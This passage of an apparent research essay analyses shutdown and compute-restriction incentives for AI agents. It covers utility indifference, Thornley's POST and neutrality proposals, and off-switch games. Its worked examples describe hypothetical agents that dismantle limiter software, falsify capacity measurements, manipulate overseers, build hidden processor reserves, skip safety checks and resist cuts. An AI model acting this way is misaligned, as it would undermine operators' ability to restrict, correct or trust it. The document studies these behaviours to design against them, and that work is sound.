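Compensation for the commanded level also fails to make the agent comply. In the 2015 model, the agent shuts down on command because U_S rewards shutdown, but an agent under a partial restriction still has its old goal. If it receives 60 points for an order to run at 0.16, it gains about 1.2 more by running at 0.17. Designers could instead base the compensation on effective capacity, so that running at 0.17 reduces it by the same 1.2 points. The agent would then be indifferent between obeying the limit and exceeding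 it.

A penalty for any difference between effective and commanded capacity would make compliance the better choice for the agent. An agent that complies never incurs the penalty, so it stays indifferent to which order it receives. This requires measuring effective capacity accurately, because an agent that could falsify the measurement would keep the 1.2 points.

### Carey's two versions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests utility indifference on a system that learns what a human values but may contain a programming error. In 10 per cent of cases, its reward function has a wrong sign. In half of those cases, the error causes a loss of 50, enough to make the whole game a losing one for the human. A shutdown instruction can prevent the loss, because the system always obeys it in a "button state", where shutdown is available, but it can also choose a route that avoids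 this state.

Carey first set the reward for shutdown equal to the reward the system would expect if it had reached the button state and then carried on. When the route avoiding the button state was slightly worse, the system went through the button state, and the human could secure an expected gain of 0.9. When that route was slightly better, a faulty system took it, and no strategy gave the human a positive expected result. Carey thinks the second case is just as realistic, since a system might find another use for the hardware or computing power that the button takes up.

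A compute limiter has the same weakness. Suppose the software that enforces the limit uses processing power equal to 1 per cent of the agent's full allowance. The agent could raise its output at full capacity from 100 to about 100.5 by dismantling the software. Compensation that makes every level worth 100 does not remove that gain. Holtman reports the same pattern in the factory, where his agent left the button alone if interfering with it lowered production by 1 per cent for one step, but pressed or disabled it if interfering raised production by 1 per cent.

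Holtman therefore recommends making interference difficult. In his example, an operations centre regularly sends a signed message that lets the agent keep its normal goal, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. The same message could also specify the commanded level.

The other version Carey considered sets the payment equal to what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown. This removes the gain from taking another route. But exact indifference leaves the system's choice undefined, so the designer has to add a rule for ties. If the rule is to defer to the human, the system will defer wherever it could shut down, because shutting down always ties with its best alternative. The human would then make the decisions the system was meant to make. Carey left this problem unsolved.

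This problem is less serious when only operators can set the restriction level. The agent is indifferent between levels 0.64 and 0.16, but at either level it prefers a better plan to a worse one. So it can leave the level to the operator and decide for itself how to do the work.

### Proposition 16 and an agent that keeps acting

Indifference to an order doesn't guarantee that the overseer gives the right one. In their Proposition 16, Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable agent under four conditions. "Weakly" means that the agent obeys the requests that actually arise, but might disobey one that has no chance of arising. The conditions are:

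1. If the agent's first decision is the best one for its normal reward given that no shutdown request comes, the overseer will be vigilant.
2. After any such first decision, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, both a request to shut down and no request have a positive probability.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down has an expected value of at least zero for the overseer.

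The shutdown utility in the proposition is a penalty k for failing to shut down on request. The proof starts from the result that a utility-indifferent agent makes its first decision as if no request will come. Conditions 1 and 2 then ensure that the overseer is vigilant and that obedience is still possible, and condition 4 ensures caution. Finally, k must be large enough to make obeying better than disobeying, which in the proof means more than twice the largest expected normal reward divided by the probability that the agent disobeys a request. If that reward is 100 and a disobedient policy ignores a request in 1 per cent of runs, k must be more than 20,000.

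Condition 1 can fail even with an off-switch. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent manipulates the overseer because doing so raises the agent's normal reward, and then obeys whatever request it receives. The manipulated overseer sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown when one is needed, and the overseer's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the agent down at the start.

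The condition is harder to meet when the agent keeps working under a restriction. The overseer must decide whether to tighten, keep or lift the restriction, often on the basis of the agent's own reports. If the agent received only a single compensatory reward, it again has an interest in those decisions. Even if it remains indifferent to them, the overseer has to choose among many levels of restriction, and vigilance as Carey and Everitt define it covers only the choice between continuing and stopping.

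Condition 2 would have to cover every level the operator might command. Cutting the power may be enough for a shutdown, but running at exactly 0.16 requires working controls on the agent and everything it has started. If an agent hands work to an outside service with no adjustable limit, it may be able to stop the service but not slow it down.

On a continuous dial, condition 3 fails as stated, because any exact level can have zero probability. Dividing the dial into a finite number of levels fixes this only if operators have some chance of using each one. If they never order 0.16, the proposition does not cover the agent's response to that order. Restoration has the same problem, because an agent that is certain its restriction will last has no defined expectation for what happens if operators lift it.

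Condition 4 would also have to hold at every level, but it fails for the agent that slows down halfway through a database move.

### Preparing for a restriction

Because the compensated total is V(1; a) at every level, the agent chooses its earlier action to do as well as possible at full capacity. Soares and colleagues proved the equivalent result for their button, that the agent acts as if no press will come. This keeps the agent from interfering, but also from preparing usefully.

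Suppose the agent can spend 2 points on a leaner version of its program. The new version is no better at full capacity, but at 0.16 it produces 50 instead of 40. If a cut to 0.16 is certain, an ordinary agent would make the change and end up with 48 instead of 40. If the compensated agent made the change, its compensation would fall from 60 to 50 and its total would be 98 instead of 100, so it will not prepare even if it knows the cut is coming.

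Holtman observed this behaviour in the factory simulation. In the last step before the button press, his agent stopped production to build a faster petrol car line that it would never use. In another simulation, the agent could have given up one car to prevent a later breakdown of its electric car machinery. It did not, and after the button press it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

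Holtman's remedy penalizes the agent 10,000 points whenever its best attainable value after a press would fall below a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent gave up some value to protect the machinery. A range of restriction levels would need a minimum for each level, and the agent would have no reason to do better than the minimum. In the example above, a minimum of 45 at 0.16 would make the leaner program worthwhile, but a minimum of 35 would not.

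He also tried paying the agent only 90 per cent of the full compensation, which made it care a little about what happened after the press. The agent then avoided building an assembly line that it couldn't stop, but it lobbied slightly for a later press. For the leaner program, a 10 per cent shortfall would be too small. If the chance of a cut is one half, the agent prepares only when more than 40 per cent of its loss goes uncompensated, which gives it more than 20 points to gain from avoiding the cut.

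### Preserving the restricting mechanism

A utility-indifferent agent is also indifferent to the equipment that makes a restriction work. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. Likewise, if a utility-indifferent agent would lose 1 point by making a set of helper programs respect the commanded level, it leaves the limit out.

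Arbital attributes the underlying objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. An agent that ignores changes in its payments over time will disapprove of its future self's choices. If it accounts for those changes, any damage to its performance after an order produces a larger payment. An action that lowers the agent's output at level 0.16 from 40 to 10 raises its compensation from 60 to 90, so the agent loses nothing.

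Holtman argues that the 2015 result depends partly on Soares and colleagues' choice to model the agent's utility function as outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In his model, the function is part of the world and the agent can change it. Suppose the agent could rewrite itself so that, after a cut to 0.16, it would pursue something else and achieve only 30 by its present standard instead of 40. Holtman's calculation still subtracts the 40 that an unaltered agent would achieve, so the compensating term stays at 60, the total falls from 100 to 90, and the agent has a reason to leave its goal alone.

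That reason can be weak. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it would delete its compensating term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and afterwards it lobbied to delay the button press. With an added penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent required 5,006 cars to accept. Holtman warns that a very large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against remote dangers such as meteorites, or give in to implausible threats against its reward function.

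The agent's incentive to preserve its own goal also does not make it limit its helpers. With the basic compensating reward, Holtman's agent was indifferent between a second assembly line that it could stop and one that it couldn't. Adding a penalty for poor performance after a button press made it choose the line it could stop. But he points out that the penalty would not work for a helper that built only engines, because the rewards after the press count only finished cars. Similarly, a designer who measures only the agent's own compute would miss unrestricted helpers.

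Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, deals with preparation and helpers more directly. The agent maximises a weighted average of its results with and without the order, using weights that its actions can't change. Carey and Everitt show that such an agent prepares for shutdown and avoids creating helpers that won't obey. Their proof assumes only that some course of action keeps obedience possible, which is weaker than condition 2 of Proposition 16.

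For restriction levels, the agent would maximise Σ w(c) V(c; a), with a fixed weight w(c) for each level. Suppose the leaner program gains 8 points at level 0.16 and loses 2 at full capacity. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on those levels, the weighted average rises by 1, so the agent prepares. This method needs no table of compensations, because an agent that can't change the weights gains nothing by making one level more likely. The designers must still decide which levels deserve preparation, and they must apply the weights again to later changes once a restriction is in force.

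The method does not ensure that the overseer is well informed, and it also fails in Carey and Everitt's manipulation example. Arbital raises the further concern that an agent which treats the order as independent of its causes may misjudge what else is true when the order comes. For example, operators might cut an agent's compute mainly when all the company's processors are busy. An agent that ignored this connection could plan to move its work to another machine in the same building when the cut came, but that machine would be just as busy.

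## Lack of preference between restriction levels

With utility indifference, one error in the compensating utility can be enough to make an agent seek out a particular restriction level. An alternative is to build an agent that lacks a preference between the levels, even when one level is made slightly better or worse.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X when it could have either, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. If the agent is indifferent, slightly improving one option is enough to make it prefer that option. If it has a *preferential gap*, its lack of preference can survive such an improvement. For example, someone torn between a career as an accountant and one as a clown would probably still be torn if the clown's salary rose a little. An agent with such gaps violates Completeness, so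 the Second Theorem doesn't apply to it. The First Theorem doesn't imply that the agent will interfere either, because that theorem assumes a preference for carrying on or for shutdown.

### From run lengths to neutrality

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes that agents have no preference between runs of different lengths, where length is the time until shutdown. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST agent that makes money for its user prefers earning $5 to earning $4 if both runs last two days, but has no preference between earning $5 in two days and $50 in three. To train such an agent, Thornley would reward it less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, a method that has worked in simple settings.

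Thornley argues that a competent agent never chooses between runs of fixed length, so a POST agent's random choice between different lengths doesn't imply that it would resist shutdown about half the time. The agent instead chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over runs. If it gave some length a probability of zero, it could never raise that estimate by updating on evidence, and it would accept terrible bets against that length. Resisting might bring shutdown at the first step with probability 0.01 and at the second with probability 0.99, while allowing shutdown reverses these probabilities. Thornley calls these same-length lotteries because both lengths are possible whether or not the agent resists.

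The next step extends POST from runs to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. This follows from POST and three further conditions:

- *Negative Dominance*: an agent that prefers one lottery to another prefers some possible run of the former to some possible run of the latter.
- *Acyclicity*: the agent's preferences never form a circle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if the agent has any preference between lotteries that share only some lengths, it also has one in the clearest cases, where one option very probably gives a better run and never gives a worse one.

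Negative Dominance covers lotteries that have no run lengths in common. For lotteries that share some lengths, Thornley imagines three equally likely states. Option A earns $3 in a one-step run in every state. Option B earns $2 in a one-step run in two of the states and $5 in a two-step run in the third. A seems better, because the agent prefers A's run in two states and has no preference in the third, where the runs differ in length. But Thornley constructs four more options, C to F, so that B has the same advantage over C, C over D, and so on until F has it over A. An agent that preferred A to B for this reason would therefore have circular preferences.

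The last ingredient is that an agent won't pay to change the probabilities of outcomes when it has no preference between them. Suppose a spinning wheel decides the flavour of a customer's free ice cream, and the customer has no preference between any of the flavours. The customer won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley argues that training will push agents towards the same behaviour, because a user who doesn't mind which of two identical coffees arrives won't want the agent to spend money influencing which one does.

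Together these conditions imply neutrality, meaning the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, suppose two actions leave the same lengths possible. If one action is at least as good as the other given every length, and better given at least one, the agent reliably chooses it, regardless of how likely each action makes each length.

### When resisting is costly

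In Thornley's main example, training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about making paperclips. It recognises that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but probably gets to keep working for a second step.

| Action | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
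| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips than resisting at each run length: 1 rather than 0 in a one-step run, and 3 rather than 2 in a two-step run.

Thorstad compares this reasoning with a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you would rather have kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. Refusing is a mistake, but only because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save the money and find it smashed. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't reasoning badly by its own standards. That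 answers the charge of bad reasoning, but not Thorstad's further objection that people often have good reason to want longer runs and that neutrality therefore hurts performance.

To extend the result beyond two options, Thornley adds a condition called Maximality, which says that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the remaining options. A neutral agent that satisfies Maximality never resists shutdown if, for each way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good given every length and better given at least one.

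Thornley thinks that in almost every situation, resisting takes time, energy or compute that the agent could have used for its goal. But if a task needs half the compute and gains nothing from the rest, the agent can use the idle half to resist without losing any value. Neutrality then no longer rules out resistance, and an agent choosing at random would sometimes resist. Designers could prevent this by making the agent treat all the compute it uses as a loss of value, whether or not the task needs it.

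An agent can also resist by accident. It might build its paperclip factory on top of the only off-button because the site was convenient. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. Redundancy helps less with a partial restriction, because one working off-switch can stop an agent, while a compute limit that works on one machine doesn't restrain processes that the agent happens to have placed on another.

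### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality alone leaves many ordinary decisions open. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the run ends early, and waiting is better if it doesn't, so neither option is better for every run length.

Thornley closes the gap with a stronger rule, Neutrality+, and the July 2026 revision of his paper retains the claim that POST and other conditions imply it. The agent works out the expected utility of each action given each possible length, adds up these figures, and chooses the action with the largest total. If u_l is the utility function for runs of length l, and X_l and Y_l are what two lotteries give in runs of that length, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

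Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

The calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the different lengths. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

Adding these figures requires a common scale. The standard axioms of expected utility give a scale for runs of one length, but they don't show how a unit of utility in a short run compares with one in a long run. Thornley sets this comparison by training the agent to be indifferent between certain pairs of gambles. Both gambles in a pair give an even chance of a short or a long run, but one pays an extra dollar in the short run and the other pays it in the long run. If the agent is indifferent, the dollar counts equally in both. The proof then moves utility between lengths without changing how the agent ranks a lottery. The lottery with the larger total always has enough utility to be made better than the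 other at every length, and neutrality then implies that the agent chooses it.

The exchange rate also lets designers decide how much weight the agent gives each length. If they want it to plan as though one length were half as likely as another, they train it to value a dollar at that length half as much as a dollar at the other. The agent then behaves like an expected-utility maximiser convinced that it can't influence when it gets shut down. Thornley compares this to a person who is certain they can't affect their risk of death. They would still save and plan, but they wouldn't spend anything on avoiding death.

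### A cut counts as an injury

Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a collision is not a shutdown. Two runs have the same length if the signal comes at the same time in both, even if a car has wrecked the robot in one of them. This is his answer to the worry that a robot that never gave anything up to prolong its run might walk into traffic.

In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the shutdown signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses the road at once, it has an even chance of scoring 4 points or being wrecked and scoring 0, so its expected score is 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses one step and scores 3, so a neutral robot waits. Neutral agents can therefore accept a loss to avoid being incapacitated in ways other than shutdown, which Thornley counts in the proposal's favour.

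This is a serious drawback for partial restrictions, because a cut in compute is also a loss of capacity without a shutdown signal. Suppose an agent works for one period and is then shut down in any case. If it allows a cut, it ends up at c = 0.16 with probability 0.9 and at full capacity with probability 0.1, for an expected value of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46. Resisting subtracts 5 points from either outcome and reverses the odds, which gives 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 95 = 89. The run has the same length in every case, so POST does not rule out the agent's preference for 89 over 46, and it resists. It would do so for any deduction up to 48 points. Unmodified POST can therefore produce an agent that accepts being switched off but resists a milder restriction.

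Threatening to switch the agent off if it resists the cut won't deter it, even if resistance makes early shutdown almost certain. For any given run length, the agent does better with more capacity, and it ignores how its choice affects the length. The operator can still carry out the threat, since the agent won't give anything up to prevent shutdown. The operator could also shut the agent down and start a new run at 0.16. That avoids a struggle over the cut, but it interrupts the work in progress, and the agent in the new run has the usual reason to seek more capacity. If the original agent cares what happens after it shuts down, it may also try to influence the next run's settings.

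### Schedules of restriction levels as contexts

The remedy is for the agent to lack preferences between restriction levels as well as between trajectory lengths. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers a starting point. It argues that a rational agent need not rank every outcome on one scale, and that designers could build tool-like systems with "locally coherent" preferences that no single utility function represents. It also sketches a generalisation of POST in which an agent has complete preferences only among trajectories that share a fixed schedule of contexts. POST is the special case with two contexts, running and shut down, where shutdown is permanent.

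If the contexts are restriction levels, the agent has preferences only between runs with the same restriction schedule. At level 0.16, it prefers producing 45 to producing 40, but it has no preference between producing 40 at that level and producing 100 at full capacity.

Thornley's proofs are about the lengths of runs, but most of the reasoning works for any way of sorting runs into classes. Replacing "length" with "schedule" gives an agent that never gives anything up to shift probability between schedules. The argument about circular preferences requires each schedule to include better and worse runs, which it does if the agent can work well or badly at some point in the schedule. Every action must also leave the same schedules possible. If restriction levels vary continuously, this again means grouping them into bins.

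An agent that is neutral between levels allows the cut in the example above. Allowing the cut gives it 40 instead of 35 if the agent ends up at 0.16, and 100 instead of 95 if it keeps full capacity. The result would be the same if the difference were half a point instead of 5 points.

A lack of preference between restriction levels doesn't require anyone to measure the loss from a restriction. If designers mistakenly add 22 points at level 0.64, both of the agent's options improve by 22 in the class where it ends up at 0.64, so its choice stays the same. If an easy batch of work doubles every value, the designers don't need to recalculate anything. They also don't have to satisfy the n − 1 equalities that a complete ranking of n levels would require.

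Neutrality+ also gives the agent a reason to prepare for restriction, which the compensated agents of the last section lacked. The leaner program from that section raises output at 0.16 from 40 to 50, but adopting it takes 2 points off the score at both levels. If the two levels count equally, the agent scores 48 + 98 = 146 with the program and 40 + 100 = 140 without it, so it adopts the program. If designers instead set the scales so that 0.16 counts for one tenth and full capacity for nine tenths, the 8-point gain at 0.16 is worth 0.8 and the 2-point loss at full capacity is worth 1.8, so the agent keeps its current program.

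The arithmetic is the same as for causal indifference, with its fixed weights, but the two methods treat information differently. A Neutrality+ agent estimates what it would achieve *given* a level, using that level as evidence about the world. In the earlier example, where cuts come when processors are busy, the agent would expect the other machine in the building to be busy too, given a cut. The same use of evidence causes problems when the agent considers resisting.

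### Commanded level or effective capacity

A designer who adopts this approach must decide whether to define the classes by the restriction level the operator ordered or by the level the agent actually has.

Suppose runs are classed by the commanded level. Before any order arrives, the agent won't give up anything to influence which one comes. Once it is ordered to run at 0.16, every run still open to it belongs to the same class, including those in which it escapes the limit. Complying produces 40. If the agent can return to full capacity by giving up 5 points, it produces 95, so it prefers to escape. It could also give up 5 points in advance to set up a hidden reserve of processors, which would let it produce 95 whichever order came. With equal scales, Neutrality+ ranks this above not preparing, by 190 to 140.

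An off-switch raises a similar question, because Thornley defines shutdown by the arrival of a signal. A run therefore has the same length whether the agent stops at the signal or carries on. This problem doesn't arise in the standard model, where pressing the button is assumed to shut the agent down. The corresponding assumption for a partial restriction is that every order to run at 0.16 takes full effect, which is much harder to guarantee.

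Now suppose the classes are defined by effective capacity. The agent no longer gives up value to escape a limit, because escaping moves it from one class to another. But accidents also move it between classes. Suppose a worn cooling fan has an even chance of failing and leaving the agent with an effective capacity of 0.16. A repair uses up 1 point of value and reduces the chance of failure to 1 in 100. The repair raises expected value from 70 to 98.4, yet the neutral agent doesn't make it, because without the repair it gets 40 rather than 39 if the fan fails and 100 rather than 99 if it doesn't.

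This choice of classes also undoes Thornley's answer about the robot and the traffic, because it puts wrecked and undamaged robots in different classes. Suppose there is a tiny chance of a wreck even if the robot waits. The robot scores 0 if it is wrecked, whether or not it waited, but if it isn't wrecked it scores 4 by crossing at once and 3 by waiting, so it crosses at once.

A third option is to classify runs by the commanded level and by how far effective capacity exceeds it. A breakdown leaves the agent below the commanded level, so the run stays in the same class and the agent will use resources to prevent the breakdown. Escaping a limit raises capacity above the commanded level and puts the run in a different class, so the agent won't use resources to escape. None of the papers discussed here proposes this scheme, but its results follow from the same definition of neutrality.

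| What the agent could pay for | Classes follow commanded level | Classes follow effective capacity | Classes follow commanded level and any excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an order for a cut | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Escaping a cut already ordered | Pays if worthwhile | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Preventing a breakdown | Pays if worthwhile | Doesn't pay | Pays if worthwhile |
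| Winding down to the ordered level | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

The last row matters because obeying can take work. An agent ordered down to 0.16 may have to save its progress, close processes and tell its helpers to stop. If this work loses the agent 1 point, all three schemes leave it with a reason not to obey. The operator must then enforce the limit from outside or give the agent a separate reason to comply.

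One way to provide that reason is to define classes by the commanded level and penalise any excess over that level within each class. A penalty of more than 55 points would make full compliance better than giving up 5 points to escape from 0.16. If the agent has complete preferences, however, a heavy penalty also gives it more reason to avoid the order. For example, if the penalty is 1,000 points and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit by accident, its expected loss from an order to run at 0.16 rises by 10 points. An agent with preferential gaps between commanded levels doesn't acquire this extra reason to avoid the order. It will instead give up as many as 10 points to remove the risk of exceeding the limit, which is what the operator wants.

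But the penalty again depends on accurate measurement and on an aversion that extends to unfamiliar methods of evasion. Thornley's doubts about training such an aversion are a large part of his case for POST. Sorting runs by excess relies less on a strong aversion, but the agent must still classify each new kind of excess correctly.

### Coarse bins and very many schedules

An agent that lacks preferences between bins can still have preferences within a bin. If a single bin covers everything from 0.16 to 0.64, an agent at the top of it can lose 40 points without leaving the bin, so it will resist a cut from 0.64 to 0.16 as an ordinary agent would.

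Narrower bins reduce the problem, but equal widths are a poor choice for the running example. With ten bins each covering a tenth of full compute, the agent can gain up to 31.6 points by moving up within the lowest bin, but only 5.1 within the highest. Setting the edges at the squares of tenths (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on) makes the maximum gain exactly 10 points in every bin, so the agent would never give up more than that to move up within one. To draw these bins, designers need some idea of how value varies with compute, as they did to set compensation. If they misjudge this, the agent has a somewhat larger incentive to move up within one bin, but it does not seek out a particular level across the whole range.

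The number of classes also grows quickly with time. A run of up to ten working steps has ten possible lengths, while four levels over ten steps give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 schedules, or 88,573 if shutdown is permanent. The ten lengths form 45 pairs between which the agent must lack a preference, whereas the full set of schedules forms about 550 billion. A million training runs would cover each schedule less than once on average, so training would have to teach a general rule that the agent could apply to schedules it had never encountered.

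Neutrality also settles fewer choices as the number of classes grows. It rules out an act of resistance only if allowing the restriction is at least as good under every possible schedule. Equipment for evading limits might be wasted under almost every schedule but help under one, and neutrality would then not rule out acquiring it.

Neutrality+ can still give an answer, but designers must then set the scales carefully. With equal scales, the agent plans as though each of the four levels were equally likely at every step. It gives less than one millionth of its total weight to the schedule that keeps it at full capacity throughout, even if it nearly always stays at full capacity in practice. Designers must fix nine exchange rates for ten lengths but more than a million for the schedules, so they would need a formula. For example, they could give full capacity a weight of 0.97 and each other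 level 0.01 at every step, then multiply the weights along each schedule. The agent would then give ten steps at full capacity about 74 per cent of the total weight.

### Recklessness when the agent keeps working

A neutral agent can behave recklessly because it ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. The chance of shutdown before the next step is 1 per cent if it works honestly and 99 per cent if it steals. If it is not shut down, it will earn another $100. The expected value is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the agent steals because $2 is better than $1 if it is shut down before the next step, and $102 is better than $101 if it is not.

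Thornley points out that any method short of perfect alignment will produce some choices people dislike. With neutrality, people can at least shut the agent down afterwards, retrain it to care about not stealing, and repeat the process whenever a new kind of bad behaviour appears. He concludes that developers need to get POST right on the first critical attempt, but can improve the rest over many attempts.

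An agent neutral between levels is just as reckless about partial restrictions. Suppose skipping a safety check gains it 1 point at any level but raises from 1 to 90 per cent the chance that it will be cut to level 0.16. The agent skips the check even though this lowers its expected value from 99.4 to 47. The prospect of having its permissions reduced after misconduct therefore won't make this agent more careful, even if operators hope it will.

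Thornley's reply still holds where operators are willing to shut the agent down, provided the agent is neutral about shutdown too. It is weaker where they only impose a partial restriction. After a shutdown the agent can do no more harm, but at 0.16 it can keep skipping checks, though more slowly. Retraining is also a large response to a small problem. Operators often choose a partial restriction because they want the work to continue, and retraining the agent after each reckless choice interrupts it. They could instead penalise known forms of recklessness in advance, at every level.

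### Resistance as evidence of power

The other exception Thornley discusses arises when an agent would learn something from resisting successfully. He changes the paperclip example so that an agent that resists and survives to the second step takes this as a sign of its own power and expects to make 10 paperclips in that step instead of 2. Resisting is now worse in a one-step run, by 0 to 1, and better in a two-step run, by 10 to 3. Neutrality therefore no longer determines the choice, but with equal scales, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4.

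The same can happen with levels. In the running example, suppose that by resisting a cut and keeping full capacity, the agent would learn that it is more skilful than it thought, which would raise its expected output at full capacity by 15 points. Resisting still removes 5 points at each level. The totals are 35 + 110 = 145 for resisting and 40 + 100 = 140 for allowing the cut, so a Neutrality+ agent resists. In general, when two levels count equally, the agent resists if the evidence adds more than twice as many points as resisting removes at each level. If a weak form of resistance removes only half a point, evidence worth slightly more than 1 point is enough.

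Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble, partly because cooperating can also bring an agent good news. If the agent lets people shut it down and they don't, it learns that they are willing to let it pursue its goals. He thinks agents will usually be more uncertain about people's willingness than about their own power, so this news will matter more. It probably matters less with routine compute cuts, because an agent that stays at full capacity may have learned only that nobody else needed the processors at the time.

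He also argues that any resistance will be feeble. An agent shows more power by surviving after hardly any effort to resist than by surviving after a great effort. In his example, the agent expects 11 paperclips at the second step if it resists with few resources, and this resistance raises its chance of reaching that step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Such feeble resistance will nearly always fail against an off-switch, but it may succeed against a cut, because the agent can gain a little capacity by leaving one old process running.

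A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to conceal what it does, so Thornley expects its resistance to be overt and easy to punish or correct. This is also less reassuring for partial restrictions, because an agent that runs at 0.17 instead of 0.16 may escape notice without hiding anything. Operators would need measurements precise enough to reveal a small excess, and a reason to check them.

His argument from experience carries over better. As an agent becomes surer of its own abilities and of how people behave, it learns less from the result of any one act of resistance, but resisting still uses up resources. Operators order partial restrictions more often than shutdowns, so an agent would get this experience sooner.

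Thornley adds that people can give agents more reason not to resist, for example by training in even a patchy aversion to resisting or by pledging to stop trading with agents they catch resisting. If an agent is neutral between levels, threatening to cut its compute further, or to shut it down, doesn't affect its choice, because it ignores changes in the chances of those levels. To affect its choice, a sanction has to leave it worse off at the levels where it might end up, for instance by giving it poorer data whatever its compute allowance.

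## Off-switch games in which the human can choose a partial intervention

Utility indifference and preferential gaps both aim to leave an agent with no reason to influence its restriction level. Another approach lets the agent care about the result but makes it unsure what the people it serves want. The agent then learns something it needs to know from their orders, as Thorstad argued about shutdown requests. It may therefore do better by leaving the decision to them (*deference*).

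### The original game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this idea with two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

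1. It acts at once, bypassing the human. This yields U.
2. It switches itself off. This yields 0.
3. It announces its plan and waits. The human either lets it act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The value of deference is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the robot's expected payoff from waiting, and the second is its expected payoff from the better of its other two options. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

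Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. The robot expects 2 from acting at once and 5 from waiting, so Δ is 3. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth 10, it still prefers to wait, but Δ is only 0.06.

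This works because the human's choice depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be a mixture of acting and switching off, which can't beat the better of the two. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

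### When the human makes mistakes

For a human who errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Their Theorem 2 states that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on that value. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. A robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain of the action's value and when the human's decisions depend more closely on that value.

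In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, so designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, as an agent would if it could propose any restriction level.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and allows any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The robot should act without waiting for the human if the value lost when the human blocks good actions exceeds the harm avoided when the human blocks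 bad ones.

Suppose an action has an 80 per cent chance of being good, with an average value of 10, and a 20 per cent chance of being bad, with an average value of −30. Acting without waiting for the human has an expected value of 2. If the human decides correctly 90 per cent of the time, waiting has an expected value of 6.6. Waiting is better only if the human decides correctly more than about 57 per cent of the time.

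This result doesn't carry over to a range of restriction levels. Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as someone who maximises the opposite of their real preferences. This works when there are two options, because the wrong one is also the worst one. But a human who should set the level at 0.64 and sets it at 0.5 has made only a small mistake, and someone with the opposite preferences wouldn't choose 0.5 either. To decide whether to defer, the agent needs to know how likely the human is to choose each level in each situation.

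### Letting the human set the level

Both papers give the human only two possible answers. The short derivation below extends the game to intermediate restriction levels and is not a published result. Let q be the restriction level at which the agent carries out its plan, where 0 is shutdown and 1 is full capacity.

If running the plan at level q yields U · q, the option to choose an intermediate level adds no value, because a rational human chooses full capacity when U is positive and shutdown when it is negative.

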